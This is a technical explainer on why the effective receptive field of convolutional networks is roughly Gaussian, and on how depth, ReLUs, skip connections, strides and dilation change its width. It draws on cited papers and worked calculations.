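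Mathematicians have studied repeated convolution with signed kernels because it is used to smooth data and solve differential equations. Diaconis and Saloff-Coste (2012), in *Convolution powers of complex functions on Z*, give a 5-wide kernel with weights −1/9, 4/9, 1/3, 4/9 and −1/9. The weights sum to 1, but the usual variance formula gives 2 × 4/9 − 2 × 4/9 = 0. The field widens as the fourth root of the number of layers, n, instead of the square root, and its limiting curve crosses zero infinitely often. After 20 layers its length scale, (n/9)^(1/4), is 1.2 pixels, whereas five equal weights would give a sigma of 6.3 pixels. Another of their kernels leads to the Airy function, which decays differently on its two sides.

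Randles and Saloff-Coste (2012), in *On the convolution powers of complex functions on Z*, show that the result of repeated convolution can also split into several packets that drift apart. They also describe two-dimensional kernels that spread as √n along one axis and as the fourth root of n along the other. Alves, Randles and Valdovinos (2026), in *Generalized Gaussian Estimates and Local Limit Theorems for Discrete Convolution Powers*, prove limit theorems for a broad class of such cases.

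All these examples repeat one kernel at every layer. A network at the start of training has a different random kernel in each layer, and its mean square gradient depends on the variances of the weights, which cannot be negative, so the objection does not apply to untrained networks. In a trained network the weights are fixed, and the only averaging left is over images and channels. None of these theorems guarantees that this has the same effect as averaging over random weights, so only measurement can show whether a trained network has a Gaussian field. Some papers state the result without restricting it to untrained networks. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), for example, invokes the central limit theorem for the absolute gradients of any cascade of convolutional layers.

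### Layers that differ

Luo and colleagues list identical weights in every layer as a condition of their result and acknowledge that real networks do not meet it, but a weaker condition is enough. Variances of independent steps add even if the steps have different distributions, and Lindeberg's version of the central limit theorem allows such steps. If step sizes are bounded, the total variance only has to grow without limit as the network gets deeper. Influence in a network that mixes 3-wide and 5-wide kernels, each with equal weights, therefore still approaches a Gaussian. Each 3-wide layer adds 2/3 to the variance, and each 5-wide layer adds 2.

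The theorem requires that no single layer supply most of the variance. Suppose a network has one 31-wide kernel and nine 3-wide kernels, all with equal weights. The wide layer contributes (31² − 1)/12 = 80 to the variance, and the other nine contribute 6 in total. The wide layer alone would produce a flat box 31 pixels across, and the narrow layers only round off its corners. Ten pixels from the centre, the influence is still 99% of its central value, compared with 56% for a Gaussian of the same variance. Adding more narrow layers would eventually make the influence roughly Gaussian, but even matching the wide layer's variance would take 120 of them. In a stack of 3-wide layers whose dilation doubles each time, adding layers does not bring the influence closer to a Gaussian, because the newest layer always supplies about three quarters of the variance.

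### ReLUs and dropout

Luo and colleagues treat each ReLU as a gate that lets the gradient through half the time, independently of the weights and of the gradient from the layers above. Each layer of gates then multiplies the gradient's variance by the same constant at every position, which preserves the Gaussian shape.

The weights, however, determine which gates are open. A weight in an early layer multiplies the gradient on its way back to the image and also affects the values of later units, and therefore their gates. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption generally fails in networks with non-linearities.

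For random weights, a symmetry argument answers much of this objection. Reversing the signs of all the weights into a unit, and of its bias if it has one, switches its gate between open and closed. Also reversing the signs of all the weights out of the unit leaves the product of the weights along every path through it unchanged. If the weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the network with reversed signs is as probable as the original. Each gate is therefore equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the path products.

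*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) states that, at any single input, a random ReLU network has exactly the same distribution as a linear network in which each unit is independently switched off with probability 1/2. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses the same random-sign technique and allows different weights to have different symmetric distributions.

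These results are for fully connected networks and do not carry over exactly to convolutional ones. A channel uses the same kernel at every position, so reversing the kernel's signs flips all the channel's gates together, and gates at different positions remain linked. The link should weaken in wide networks, where any single weight has little effect on a gate. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) proves that activations and weights become roughly independent, in the sense used in random matrix theory, as the width of a randomly initialised network of any architecture tends to infinity.

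*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites a related proof about the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how very wide networks learn. The proof shows that, for convolutional networks and ResNets, treating the backward-pass weights as independent of the forward-pass weights gives the correct kernel. Neither result deals with the shape of an input-gradient map, but they make the independence assumption credible for a wide network before training. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the images, so the symmetry argument no longer applies.

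Luo and colleagues give the constant for a layer of ReLUs as 1/4, but it should be 1/2. Let s be the slope of the ReLU, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let G be the gradient that reaches it. Because G has mean zero, the variance after the gate is

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2 G^2] = \mathbb{E}[s^2]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}[G],$$

since s² = s and the mean of s is 1/2. The figure of 1/4 is the variance of s, which is 1/2 − 1/4. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which Luo and colleagues cite for the assumption that activations are symmetric, had already derived the factor of 1/2 for the backward pass. It proposed initial weights with twice the variance that a linear network would need, to cancel the factor. Over 20 layers the two constants lead to variances that differ by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The factor is the same at every pixel, however, so the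 error does not affect the shape or the width of the field.

The paper's supplement contains a similar error for dropout, a training technique that switches off each unit at random with probability r. The supplement multiplies the variance by (1 − r)² at each layer, but the correct factor is 1 − r. The variable that indicates whether a unit stays on is 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is 1 − r, and the supplement uses the square of its mean instead. The correct factor is also the same at every pixel, so the conclusion that dropout preserves the Gaussian shape still holds.

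### More than one channel

Luo and colleagues derive their results for one channel per layer and say that similar results are easy to obtain for more channels. Another NeurIPS reviewer did not find it obvious that the argument would still hold with more channels.

For random weights, the argument also holds when the network has several channels. A path then passes through a channel as well as a position at each intermediate layer. If each of the n − 1 intermediate layers has c channels, every route through the positions splits into $c^{n-1}$ paths, which multiplies the path count by the same factor at every pixel. Paths through different channels use different weights, so the cross terms still average to zero. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* also allows any number of channels in its backward calculation, and that number changes the variance only by a constant factor.

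In a trained network, kernels can differ between channels. Suppose half of the channels have kernels concentrated on the middle weight, the other half have spread-out kernels, and the two groups mix only in the last layer. The field is then the sum of a narrow Gaussian and a wide one, and it has a sharper peak and heavier tails than any single Gaussian. If the channels mix at every layer, most paths pass through kernels of both kinds and the difference largely averages out.

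### How many layers are enough

For equal weights, the approximation is good even in shallow networks. With 3-wide kernels, the Gaussian formula overestimates the central value by 9% after three layers, 4% after five, 2% after ten and 1% after twenty.

Depth alone isn't enough to make the influence look Gaussian, because the walk must also take nonzero steps often enough. If a kernel has 98% of its weight in the middle and 1% on each side, about 69% of the influence is still on the central pixel after 20 layers, with the rest spread around it. The distribution would need many more layers to look Gaussian.

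Luo and colleagues add two cautions about this limit. First, the Gaussian keeps widening with depth, so the field converges to a fixed curve only after distances are divided by √n. Second, the central limit theorem describes the total influence over a range of pixels, so the value at a single pixel can deviate from the Gaussian. A local version of the theorem, which Diaconis and Saloff-Coste quote, addresses much of the second caution. For non-negative kernels, the error at every pixel becomes small compared with 1/√n, the order of magnitude of the central value. The local version excludes kernels such as (1, 0, 1), whose paths reach only every other pixel.

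An error in the Gaussian approximation that is small relative to the central pixel's influence can still be very large relative to the influence of a pixel near the edge. The following values, calculated for 20 layers of 3-wide kernels with equal weights, show where the approximation becomes inaccurate.

| Distance from the centre | Distance in sigmas | Actual share of paths | Share according to the Gaussian | Gaussian ÷ actual |
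|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.0434 | 0.0428 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.00245 | 0.00257 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 117 |

With 20 layers, only one of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) paths reaches the outermost pixel in a row, and the Gaussian overestimates that pixel's influence by a factor of about 117. At the corner of a two-dimensional field, the factor is 117², or about 14,000. The overestimate grows as layers are added. With 40 layers, the Gaussian is accurate to within half a percent at the center but overestimates the outermost pixel in a row by a factor of almost 90,000.

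This hardly affects the ERF size, because the threshold that defines it lies about 9 pixels from the centre in this example, and the Gaussian is accurate to within a few percent there. Pixels 15 or more away from the centre account for only 0.003% of the row's influence. The error does matter on a logarithmic map and when estimating how strongly a distant pixel can affect the unit. A Gaussian also never reaches zero, even outside the TRF.

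### Simulated shapes

Luo and colleagues compared the theory with simulated networks of 3×3 kernels. Two sets of networks had no non-linearity, one with all weights equal to 1 and the other with random weights. A third set had random weights and ReLUs. Their conference poster shows maps for 5, 10, 20 and 40 layers, with TRFs 11, 21, 41 and 81 pixels wide. They describe the shapes as perfectly Gaussian without ReLUs and nearly Gaussian with them.

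"Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" shows maps for 20-layer random networks with two S-shaped non-linearities, tanh and sigmoid. Small initial weights keep these functions in their nearly linear range, so the linear theory should apply approximately. As the weights grow during training, the approximation becomes harder to justify.

The maps with equal weights are a weak test, since path counting already gives their exact values. The random networks test more of the argument, but Luo and colleagues judged the fit by eye. Two NeurIPS reviewers objected. One wrote that the blob in the averaged map could be a Gaussian or some other symmetric shape, and asked how well a Gaussian fitted. The other asked for a quantitative measure of how far the fields were from Gaussian. The published paper reports fitted slopes for how the field grows with depth,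 but no measure of fit for its shape. Kim and colleagues published such a measure, R², for trained ResNets in 2021.

The reviewer who asked about the blob also noted that individual filters had many different shapes even with random weights, and asked whether Luo and colleagues could characterise these shapes. Irregular maps are expected because the cross terms between paths cancel only on average. In a single network, the cross terms can be as large as the squared terms, so some pixels near the centre have almost no gradient while their neighbours have a strong one.

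The overall size of the gradient also varies widely from one random network to the next. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, study fully connected ReLU networks whose depth and width grow together, and find that the logarithm of the gradient's size is approximately Gaussian. The size therefore has a long upper tail, so a few networks can dominate an average over 20 runs, especially an average of squares. Scaling each network's map to the same total before averaging would prevent this, but the result would no longer be the variance the theory describes.

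The spread is greatest at the edge of the receptive field in a network with one channel. The gradient at the outermost pixel is a single product of n weights, and if the weights are normally distributed, the geometric mean of its square is $e^{-1.27n}$ times the ordinary mean. For 20 layers that is about one part in 100 billion. In almost every such network, the outermost pixel therefore has far less influence than one would expect even from the exact formula for the variance. With more channels, the gradient is a sum of many products and varies less.

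### Derivations by diffusion

Heat that starts at one point of a metal bar spreads out in a Gaussian whose width grows as the square root of time. In *Capacity allocation through neural network layers*, Donier (2019) derives the Gaussian field from the same kind of diffusion, with depth in place of time. He measures influence by capacity rather than gradients. Capacity describes how a model's independent parameters are distributed over the parts of its input.

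In his model, each unit passes its capacity back to its inputs in proportion to the squares of the connecting weights, which he scales to add up to 1. The squares act as the step probabilities of a random walk, and because squares are never negative, the signs of the weights do not matter. Donier then considers a network of very many layers that each change their input only slightly. In one dimension, the capacity π at position x follows the diffusion equation

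$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial t} = -v\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x} + D\,\frac{\partial^2 \pi}{\partial x^2},$$

where t is the fraction of the layers crossed on the way back from the output, v is a drift and D sets the rate of spreading. If the layers vary at random, the drift cancels by symmetry. Capacity that starts at one unit then becomes a Gaussian with variance 2Dt, so its width grows as the square root of the number of layers crossed.

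Donier's derivation requires the network's inputs to be independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. It also requires a "pseudo-random" non-linearity, whose outputs for two almost identical inputs are unrelated. On his scale from 1 for a linear function to 0 for a pseudo-random one, the ReLU is at 1/2, so his result does not strictly cover it. He notes that his assumptions and derivation are very similar to those of Luo and colleagues. His work is therefore evidence that the Gaussian shape does not depend on using gradients to measure influence, but it does not independently test the assumptions.

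*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) applies the same idea in the forward direction. It starts with an image containing a single bright pixel and assumes homogeneous filters, which spread each value evenly over its neighbourhood. After L layers the pixel has become a Gaussian whose standard deviation the paper gives as √L. For 3-wide filters the random-walk formula gives √(2L/3), which is about 18% less but also proportional to √L. Homogeneous filters again exclude negative weights, so this derivation also does not show what happens to the shape in a trained network.

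## Depth and skip connections

In a plain stack of n identical layers, the effective receptive field's width, sigma, grows as √n and the TRF's width grows as n, so the ratio of effective to theoretical width falls as 1/√n and the ratio of their areas as 1/n. Luo and colleagues derived this law for networks without skip connections, which most deep networks now have. Skip connections change how much variance each layer adds, and in a deep network they can nearly stop the effective field from growing.

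### The square-root law for plain stacks

For n 3×3 layers with stride 1 and equal weights, the TRF is 2n + 1 pixels wide, sigma is √(2n/3) and the ERF size is 4.41 sigma. The table's entries for five depths are calculated from these formulas, not measured.

| Layers | TRF in pixels | Sigma | ERF size | ERF size ÷ TRF | Share of the TRF's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 8 | 0.73 | 54% |
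| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 11 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 16 | 0.39 | 15% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 23 | 0.28 | 8% |
| 80 | 161 | 7.3 | 32 | 0.20 | 4% |

Doubling the depth roughly doubles the TRF but multiplies the ERF size by only 1.41. A stack of 112 layers has a TRF wide enough to cover a 224-pixel image. By the same formulas, an ERF size of 224 pixels would take almost 3,900 layers.

Luo and colleagues tested the law in 2016 on artificial networks of different depths. They plotted ERF size against depth on logarithmic axes, where the slope of a straight line is the exponent of a power law. The fitted slope was 0.56 for ERF size and −0.43 for its ratio to the TRF, compared with predictions of 0.5 and −0.5. The two slopes are not independent evidence, because the TRF's own slope is close to 1, so dividing by it lowers the slope by about 1.

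The exponent of 0.56 is a little high. With equal weights, counting pixels above the threshold gives a slope slightly under 0.5 for depths from 5 to 40. The way the researchers combined gradients may explain part of the difference. A map of root-mean-square gradients is √2 times wider than a map of variances, so in a five-layer network, 109 of the TRF's 121 pixels are above the threshold. The edge of the TRF limits the field's size only at small depths, which steepens the fitted line. For 5, 10, 20 and 40 layers, this effect alone raises the slope to about 0.54.

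### Measurements on trained ResNets

In 2021, Kim and colleagues found no square-root growth in the deeper ResNets. The table gives their Gaussian fits for the last 7×7 layer of nine networks, before and after fine-tuning on Caltech-101. Each sigma is the average of the horizontal and vertical values.

| Network | TRF | Sigma, ImageNet weights | R² | Sigma after fine-tuning | R² after fine-tuning |
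|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 75 | 0.908 | 70 | 0.953 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 97 | 0.785 | 80 | 0.907 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64 | 0.945 | 58 | 0.962 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 | 0.937 | 59 | 0.933 |
| ResNet-152 | 1451 | 60 | 0.930 | 60 | 0.916 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 427 | 69 | 0.908 | 63 | 0.951 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 971 | 77 | 0.889 | 66 | 0.912 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 427 | 60 | 0.954 | 60 | 0.963 |
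| Wide-ResNet-101 | 971 | 58 | 0.944 | 62 | 0.935 |

The TRF more than triples from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but sigma falls slightly with the ImageNet weights and rises by 3% after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues conclude that the ERF saturates as a ResNet gets deeper, contrary to the square-root law.

Sigma does grow with depth in some of their other pairs. It rises by 29% from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, or by 14% after fine-tuning. In ResNeXt, a variant that splits each 3×3 convolution into parallel groups, it rises by 12% from 50 to 101 layers, or by 6% after fine-tuning. The evidence for saturation therefore comes mainly from the ordinary and widened ResNets with 50 or more layers.

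These results do not refute the law for plain stacks. The 2016 depth experiment used untrained networks without strides, whereas the ResNets had strides, skip connections and trained weights, any of which could change how the field grows.

### The checkerboard

Kim and colleagues trace the checkerboard of strong and weak pixels in their maps to kernels of odd width with stride 2.

Consecutive placements of a 3-wide kernel with stride 2 overlap by one pixel. If the weights are equal, that pixel has twice the influence of its neighbours. In two dimensions, the relative influences are 1, 2 and 4, depending on whether a pixel lies in an overlap along neither axis, one axis or both. A 7-wide kernel with stride 2 gives a milder pattern, since pixels lie alternately under three and four placements. ResNets open with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 pooling layer, both with stride 2. Later stages halve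 the grid again with 3×3 kernels in the blocks and 1×1 kernels on the skip connections. The 1×1 kernels read only one position in four, and the patterns from all these layers multiply.

A 4-wide kernel with stride 2 covers every pixel exactly twice. Kim and colleagues used this to test their explanation. They added a row and a column of zeros to each odd-sized kernel with stride 2, which left the network's output unchanged. They then fine-tuned the network so the new weights could change. The checkerboard disappeared from the map of a 101-layer ResNeXt.

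Removing the checkerboard made ResNet-101 about one percentage point less accurate on Caltech-101, but the network learned an artificial task faster. The task was to tell a small black square from a small red one at a random place in a photograph. ResNet-101 passed 90% accuracy after an average of 10 epochs without the checkerboard, compared with 28 with it.

The checkerboard does not explain the saturation, because it is a pattern a few pixels across on top of a field more than a hundred pixels wide.

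### The edge of the image

A more serious problem is that the 224-pixel images may cut off part of each field. A Gaussian with a sigma of 60 pixels falls only to 17% of its peak height at the middle of the image's edge. For ResNet-34, with a sigma of 97 pixels, it falls only to about half. The width then has to be estimated from the top half of the curve, which may be one reason ResNet-34 has the lowest R².

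Zero padding also changes the field inside the image. A random walk that traces the gradient back from the central unit ends if it steps onto the padding, because the zeros do not depend on the image. Pixels near the edge therefore lose paths that would have left the image and come back. Heat behaves the same way in a metal bar whose ends are held at zero temperature. Its profile settles into a single arch of a cosine, whatever its width would have been in a longer bar.

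For a 224-pixel image, the arch is cos(πx/224), where x is the distance from the centre. A least-squares Gaussian fit to this arch has a sigma of about 58 pixels. In this calculation, sigma seems to level off near 60 pixels as layers are added, even in a network without skip connections. The calculation assumes equal weights, or random weights and a map of variances. For root-mean-square gradients, the limit is about 76 pixels.

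Two observations suggest that the image edge isn't the whole explanation. ResNet-34 reached 97 pixels on images of the same size, so neither limit is strict for a trained network. In 2022, Ding and colleagues found that going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 enlarged the field only slightly on images 1,024 pixels wide, where the edge is more than four times as far from the centre. Skip connections are a possible cause that does not depend on image size.

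### Counting routes through a residual network

In a residual block, a signal can go through the branch, usually two convolutional layers with their normalisation and non-linearities, or take the skip connection around it. A network of D such blocks therefore has 2^D routes, each defined by which branches the signal enters. Each route contains many paths because each convolution can also move the signal to a different spatial position.

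*Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) contains the first analysis of how these routes shape the ERF. A route that skips d of the D branches is a plain stack of (D − d)q convolutional layers, where q is the number of layers per branch, and its field is roughly Gaussian. The field of the whole network is the sum of these Gaussians, each weighted by $\binom{D}{d}$, the number of routes that skip d branches.

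The largest group of routes skips half of the branches. Its width is proportional to √(Dq/2), which is about 71% (1/√2) of the width for the route through every branch. Luo and colleagues concluded that skip connections make the ERF smaller, but they had no explicit formula for its size.

For equal weights, the random walk supplies one. Scale the branch so that its weights add up to 1, like those of the skip connection. The block's kernel is then

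$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,K,$$

where δ is the identity, which leaves the signal where it is, and K is the combined kernel of the branch. At each block, the walk stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes the branch's steps. If K is symmetric and has variance v, the block has variance v/2. The blocks are independent, so their variances add:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{D\,v}{2}.$$

Two 3-wide layers have a variance of v = 4/3, so each block adds 2/3 to the total variance, the same as one 3-wide layer without a skip connection. Sixteen blocks give a sigma of 3.3 pixels, compared with 4.6 for the same 32 layers without skip connections.

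The central limit theorem applies to the blocks as it does to single layers, so the field is still approximately Gaussian. After 16 blocks, its central value is only about 1% above that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The sum of many Gaussians is this close to a single Gaussian because most routes enter a similar number of branches, here 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.

Equal branches therefore narrow the field by a constant factor but don't change how it grows with depth, so quadrupling the number of blocks still doubles sigma. Counting routes cannot explain why ResNet-152's field is no larger than ResNet-50's, unless some routes carry much more of the gradient than others.

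### Short routes carry most of the gradient

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how the gradient depends on the length of a route. They trained a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. For each length k, they ran a batch of images through the whole network, then picked k blocks at random. During the backward pass, they let the gradient through only the branches of those k blocks and only the skip connections of the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length.

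The gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches it had crossed. Veit and colleagues multiplied the average gradient at each route length by the number of routes of that length. Nearly all of the total came from routes crossing 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all routes. More than 95% of routes cross between 19 and 35 branches, but they contributed almost nothing to the gradient.

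They then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch, so that route lengths clustered around 11.5 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deleting a single block from the trained network also did little harm, unless that block halved the grid. Deleting any layer from a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance.

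The measured range fits a simple model in which every branch multiplies the gradient by the same factor c. Routes of length k then contribute in proportion to $\binom{54}{k}c^k$, a binomial distribution. With c = 0.26, its mean is 11 branches and its standard deviation is 3, so 5 to 17 branches lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

However, multiplying the number of routes by the size of their gradients assumes that gradients from different routes reinforce one another. If their signs are unrelated, their squares add instead, and each branch contributes a factor of c², or 0.07. The mean route length then falls to about 3.4 branches. If every block adds the same variance, routes of 27, 11 and 3.4 branches give receptive fields with sigmas of 71%, 45% and 25% of the value for the route through all 54.

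The experiment by Veit and colleagues shows that routes have very unequal weights. The widths are a deduction from that result. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of a single unit's value, and they did not map it over the image.

*The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) cites the ensemble view but still gives all routes the same weight. It defines effective depth as the average number of convolutions over all routes, which counts half the layers of each residual block. This describes the architecture reasonably well, but it would overestimate how far the gradient spreads in a network like the one with 54 blocks.

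### Residual branches that shrink with depth

Batch normalisation is one reason long routes are weak even before training. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, track the variance of the signal through a network with random weights. Without normalisation, each branch preserves the variance of its input. The branch and the skip connection then contribute equally, as in the equal-branch case above, so the variance doubles at every block.

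With batch normalisation, the branch first rescales its input to variance 1, so its output also has a variance of about 1. The signal on the skip connection is not rescaled, and every block adds another 1 to its variance. By the l-th block, the skip connection carries a variance of about l and the branch still adds only 1. The branch's share of the output is therefore

$$\frac{1}{l+1}.$$

The tenth residual branch supplies 9% of the variance of its block's output, and the fiftieth supplies 2%. De and Smith checked the underlying claim by passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional ResNet. The variance on the skip connection grew in proportion to depth, by slightly less than 1 per block, and they suggest that zero padding caused the shortfall.

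They also note that whatever factor scales the signal through a branch scales the gradient on its way back. The branch therefore has the same share of the gradient's variance, which makes it possible to calculate the ERF. The following derivation combines their result with the random walk. Neither paper contains it. At block l, the walk enters the branch with probability 1/(l + 1) and otherwise stays where it is. Adding the variances of D blocks gives

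$$\sigma^2 = v\sum_{l=1}^{D}\frac{1}{l+1} \approx v\,(\ln D - 0.42).$$

The variance now grows as the logarithm of the number of blocks, so sigma grows as the square root of that logarithm. The table compares the three cases for blocks with two 3×3 layers and no strides.

| Blocks | TRF in pixels | Sigma without skip connections | Sigma with equal branches | Sigma with shares of 1/(l + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
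| 4 | 17 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 65 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 257 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 1025 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 2.6 |

Going from 16 to 64 blocks raises sigma from 1.8 to only 2.2 pixels. Doubling sigma from 1.8 to 3.6 pixels would take about 26,000 blocks.

The sum in the formula is also the average number of branches the walk enters. For 54 blocks, it is 3.6. This is close to the 3.4 branches estimated from measurements by Veit and colleagues, assuming that the squares of the gradients add. The agreement is encouraging, but their network was trained, while the formula describes an untrained one.

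With so few steps, the field is also less Gaussian. The probability that the walk skips every branch is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... = 1/(D + 1). For 16 blocks, 6% of the influence stays on the central pixel without entering any branch, compared with 0.0015% for equal branches. This gives the field a sharp peak, which would stand out less in a real network because the opening layers spread it over several pixels.

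### Narrow fields and trainable networks

The same property that keeps the field narrow makes very deep networks trainable. De and Smith trained Wide-ResNets with 16, 100 and 1,000 layers on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, the deepest reached 94.6% accuracy. They also tested a version without normalisation, dividing each block's output by √2. This stops the variance from growing, but the branch and the skip connection still contribute equally to the output. Accuracy in this version was 92.4% with 16 layers and 88.9% with 100, and the 1,000-layer network did not train.

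They could also train the deepest network without normalisation by multiplying each branch by a learnable number α that started at 1/√D or less. With α = 1/√D, each branch has a share of 1/(D + 1). The D shares add up to just under 1, so the variance of the field stays close to v and sigma is about 1.2 pixels at any depth. They recommend starting with α = 0, which makes every block begin as the identity. The field at the start of training is then no wider than that of the layers outside the blocks. A 1,000-layer network that started this way reached 94.3% accuracy, so a tiny initial field does not prevent a network from becoming accurate.

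Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, prove a related result for networks with infinitely many channels. They set α = L^(−γ), where L is the number of residual blocks and γ is greater than 1/2 and at most 1. As L grows, the network's kernel comes to depend on a single pixel. They consider this limit undesirable and recommend α = 1 for convolutional networks. The random walk gives the same boundary at γ = 1/2. Each branch has a share of about α², so the walk enters about L^(1 − 2γ) branches, which tends to zero when γ is greater than 1/2.

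### Does this explain the saturation?

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured the ERF of untrained residual networks at a range of depths, with and without skip connections. Such an experiment would directly test the logarithmic growth. The available evidence is a comparison with the trained ResNets, a comparison at a single depth, and a series of networks trained on a physics problem.

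For the ResNets, the calculation has to include strides. A step at jump j moves the walk j pixels, so it adds j² times as much variance as a one-pixel step. The first block of each later stage also normalises its skip connection, so the activation variance returns to about 1 there and the count l starts again. The table compares the factor by which sigma should grow between two networks, calculated from their layer lists, with the growth in the fitted values.

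| Comparison | TRF | Without skip connections | With shares of 1/(l + 1) | Measured, ImageNet weights | Measured after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | ×2.07 | ×1.41 | ×1.24 | ×1.29 | ×1.14 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | ×2.27 | ×1.45 | ×1.13 | ×0.95 | ×1.02 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | ×3.40 | ×1.74 | ×1.18 | ×0.94 | ×1.03 |

If the branches were equal, the factors would be almost the same as without skip connections. Assuming that the branches shrink gives factors much closer to the measurements, and predicts a larger gain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 than from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. But it still predicts an 18% increase for ResNet-152 that Kim and colleagues did not find.

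The calculation is rough because the derivation of the 1/(l + 1) share assumes that nothing follows each addition, whereas these ResNets apply a ReLU there. The predicted widths are also too small, at 27 pixels for ResNet-50 and 32 for ResNet-152, against measured values of about 60. Part of that difference comes from comparing variances with rectified gradients, which give a wider map, and part may come from training. Comparing growth factors is fairer because any constant factor cancels.

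Barzilai and colleagues trained networks with L = 8 on CIFAR-10, with and without skip connections, and mapped their gradients using the method of Luo and colleagues. The ResNet had more weight at the centre of its field than the same network without skip connections, and the corresponding infinite-width kernels differed in the same way. They rescaled all the maps to run from 0 to 1 and did not report widths. The comparison supports the claim that skip connections narrow the field, but it used only one depth, so it cannot show whether they slow the field's growth with depth.

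Barzilai and colleagues offer an explanation based on the eigenvalues of a network's kernel. The larger the eigenvalue for a pattern, the sooner the network learns it. They prove a lower bound on the eigenvalues of a ResNet that is a weighted sum of the bounds for plain networks of every depth from 1 to L. The shallow networks in the sum have small receptive fields, so the bound is larger for patterns confined to nearby pixels. A larger lower bound doesn't guarantee a larger eigenvalue, but the eigenvalues they computed numerically were also larger for nearby pixels than for distant ones.

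Lan and colleagues (2025) varied depth most systematically. They trained networks of several depths to predict how crystal grains would change after 10, 100 or 1,000 steps of a simulation. The networks had no strides, and their padding wrapped around from one side of the image to the other, so no path ended at an edge. As the TRF grew, the ERF levelled off for all three prediction times. It levelled off at a larger size for longer prediction times, when more distant grains can affect the result.

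Skip connections alone cannot explain that pattern, because all three groups used the same set of architectures. Lan and colleagues conclude that the physics of the task sets the limit. Prediction error fell steeply with depth until the ERF levelled off and more slowly afterwards, which supports their conclusion. Their blocks also differ from ordinary ResNet blocks in that they concatenate the input and the branch's output along the channel dimension and combine them with a learned 1×1 convolution, so training can directly change the share of each.

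It is harder to say how large a region image classification requires. ResNet-50's effective receptive field may already be large enough to recognise a bird or a chair, in which case extra layers would not widen it even if the skip connections allowed it. Kim and colleagues measured only trained networks, so their results cannot show whether the task or the architecture sets the limit.

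## Stride, dilation and kernel size

In a stack of 3×3 layers with stride 1, each layer moves the random walk by at most one pixel, and sigma reaches only 3.7 pixels after 20 layers. Strides, dilation and larger kernels widen the field much faster than adding layers does, because they lengthen the steps.

### The variance rule

In a layer with jump j and dilation d, neighbouring kernel weights lie j × d pixels apart on the image, so each step of the walk is j × d times as long and adds (jd)² times as much variance. With equal weights, the variance of the whole network is

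$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} (j_l\, d_l)^2\, \frac{k_l^2-1}{12}.$$

The TRF formula also multiplies the kernel's span by the jump, but it does not square the jump. Late layers have the largest jumps, so they account for a greater share of the ERF than of the TRF.

VGG-16 has no skip connections, so the rule applies to it directly. Max pooling passes the gradient to one position in each window. If every position is equally likely to hold the maximum, a 2×2 pooling layer behaves on average like a 2-wide kernel with equal weights and adds j²/4. The table gives the results.

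| Stage | Jump | Variance added by convolutions | Variance added by pooling | Sigma after the stage | TRF after the stage | Sigma ÷ TRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.3 | 1 | 2.8 | 16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 6.6 | 44 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 8 | 128 | 16 | 13.7 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 16 | 512 | 64 | 27.6 | 212 | 0.13 |

A sigma of 27.6 pixels corresponds to an ERF about 122 pixels wide, which is 58% of the TRF's width and a third of its area. The last three convolutions and the pooling layer after them contribute 75% of the variance but only 53% of the TRF's width. Adding a 3×3 convolution to the fifth stage would raise sigma by about 3 pixels, to 30.6, while adding it to the first stage would raise sigma by only about a hundredth of a pixel.

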